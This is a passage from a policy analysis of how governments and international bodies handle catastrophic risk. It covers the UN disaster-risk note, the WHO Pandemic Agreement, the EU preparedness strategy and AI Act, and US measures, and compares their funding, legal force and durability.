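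The UN's disaster-risk office has made some progress on research, a cheaper broad measure. The briefing note by Stauffer and colleagues treats hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes as part of ordinary disaster policy. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, an advocacy organisation in Geneva, paid for the note's literature review and expert survey. The office and the International Science Council also commissioned a background review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), which was published two years after the note. Advocates thus got extinction onto a UN body's agenda by paying for some research. However, the note is not binding, and its effect depends on whether national officials use it when they draw up their own lists of risks.

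The WHO Pandemic Agreement is much more specific and took far more effort. Governments adopted it in May 2025, after more than three years of negotiations that began in the aftermath of Covid-19. It covers surveillance, prevention and access to vaccines. Manufacturers that join its scheme for sharing pathogen samples would aim to make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

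Unlike the emergency platform, the agreement is designed to be binding, but a treaty on one class of hazard can exist for a long time before it has any legal effect. Governments left the details of the sharing scheme to an annex, and the agreement can't open for signature until they have settled it. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States, home to many of the largest vaccine companies, withdrew from the negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026.

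Even treaties in force often fall short of their terms. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* finds that international law covers several catastrophic hazards, including climate change and nuclear weapons, but "usually inadequately" and often without clear means of enforcement. This is a reason to give an international agreement less weight than a domestic law when judging whether advocates have succeeded.

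### The European Union

The EU adopted the all-hazards approach just as the United States was abandoning the term. The European Commission published its Preparedness Union Strategy on 26 March 2025, eight days after Trump signed his order. Its 30 main actions include a central crisis hub, a common assessment of risks and threats, better stockpiles and advice to households to keep 72 hours of supplies. The war in Ukraine was a large part of the motive, but the strategy also covers pandemics, cyberattacks and natural disasters.

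The strategy creates no legal duties by itself, so each substantial part needs its own law or budget. In July 2025 the Commission proposed €10.7 billion for civil protection and health emergencies for 2028 to 2034. That would be much more for general preparedness than Britain has set aside for its resilience plan, but it depends on a long budget negotiation between member states and the European Parliament.

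The AI Act was already law by then, with fines of up to a percentage of a company's worldwide turnover. Its longest list of duties applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls medical devices. Despite the name, few of these systems could cause a catastrophe. The first of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

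The AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models matter more for existential risk than the duties Europe has postponed, which are mostly about discrimination, product safety and similar harms. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. These duties began to apply in August 2025. The delay did not remove them, though an advocate who hears that Europe has delayed its AI law could easily think it had.

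### Funding, legal force and durability

| Measure | Scope | Funding | Legal force | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US catastrophic risk act | Broad | None attached | Binds officials, no penalty | Still law, mostly without visible results |
| Order 14239 and the 2026 strategy | Broad | None attached | Binds federal agencies | Any later president can revoke them |
| US DNA-screening policy | Specific | Enforced through research grants | Condition of federal money | Has survived one change of party, in a new version |
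| California's frontier AI law | Specific | Companies bear most costs | Fines | Faces federal opposition |
| UN emergency platform | Broad | None | None | Governments did not create it |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Pandemics only | Mostly left to members | Binding after 60 ratifications | Lacks the United States |
| EU preparedness strategy | Broad | €10.7 billion proposed for related work | None by itself | Depends on later laws and budgets |
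| EU AI Act | Specific | Companies bear most costs | Large fines | Lawmakers postponed some duties |

Broad and specific measures differ in legal force here, whereas in Britain they hardly did. The DNA policy and both AI laws put duties on laboratories or companies, and an authority can withhold money or impose a fine when they fail to comply. The broad measures put duties on governments themselves, and usually nobody has the power or the wish to penalise a government department for a plan it hasn't written. This difference comes partly from what advocates ask for, since there is no company that a state could fine for neglecting catastrophic risk in general.

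Measures with stronger legal force have also met stronger opposition. European lawmakers, for example, postponed AI duties that businesses had complained about. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act has faced no such opposition. Its annex has apparently gone unwritten because Congress set no deadline, provided no money and put no powerful official in charge, and the department could neglect it without consequences for anyone.

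The two kinds of measure did not differ so clearly in funding. Congress gave the broad Act no money, but it also refused the largest specific request, which was for pandemics. Even well-studied hazards can wait a long time for attention. In 2025, a working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, drew on numerous earlier reviews to list urgent repairs to American biodefence, according to CSIS's *Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*. Those reviews had addressed a specific risk, but that had not been enough to get all the gaps closed.

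Eight measures are too few to show that either kind generally does better, especially as they come from very different political systems and some are barely a year old. They are better evidence for writing deadlines into measures. The US resilience strategy came out a year after its deadline and the DNA policy 15 months after its own. The annex had no deadline, and four years after Congress required it, there is no public sign that anyone has written it.
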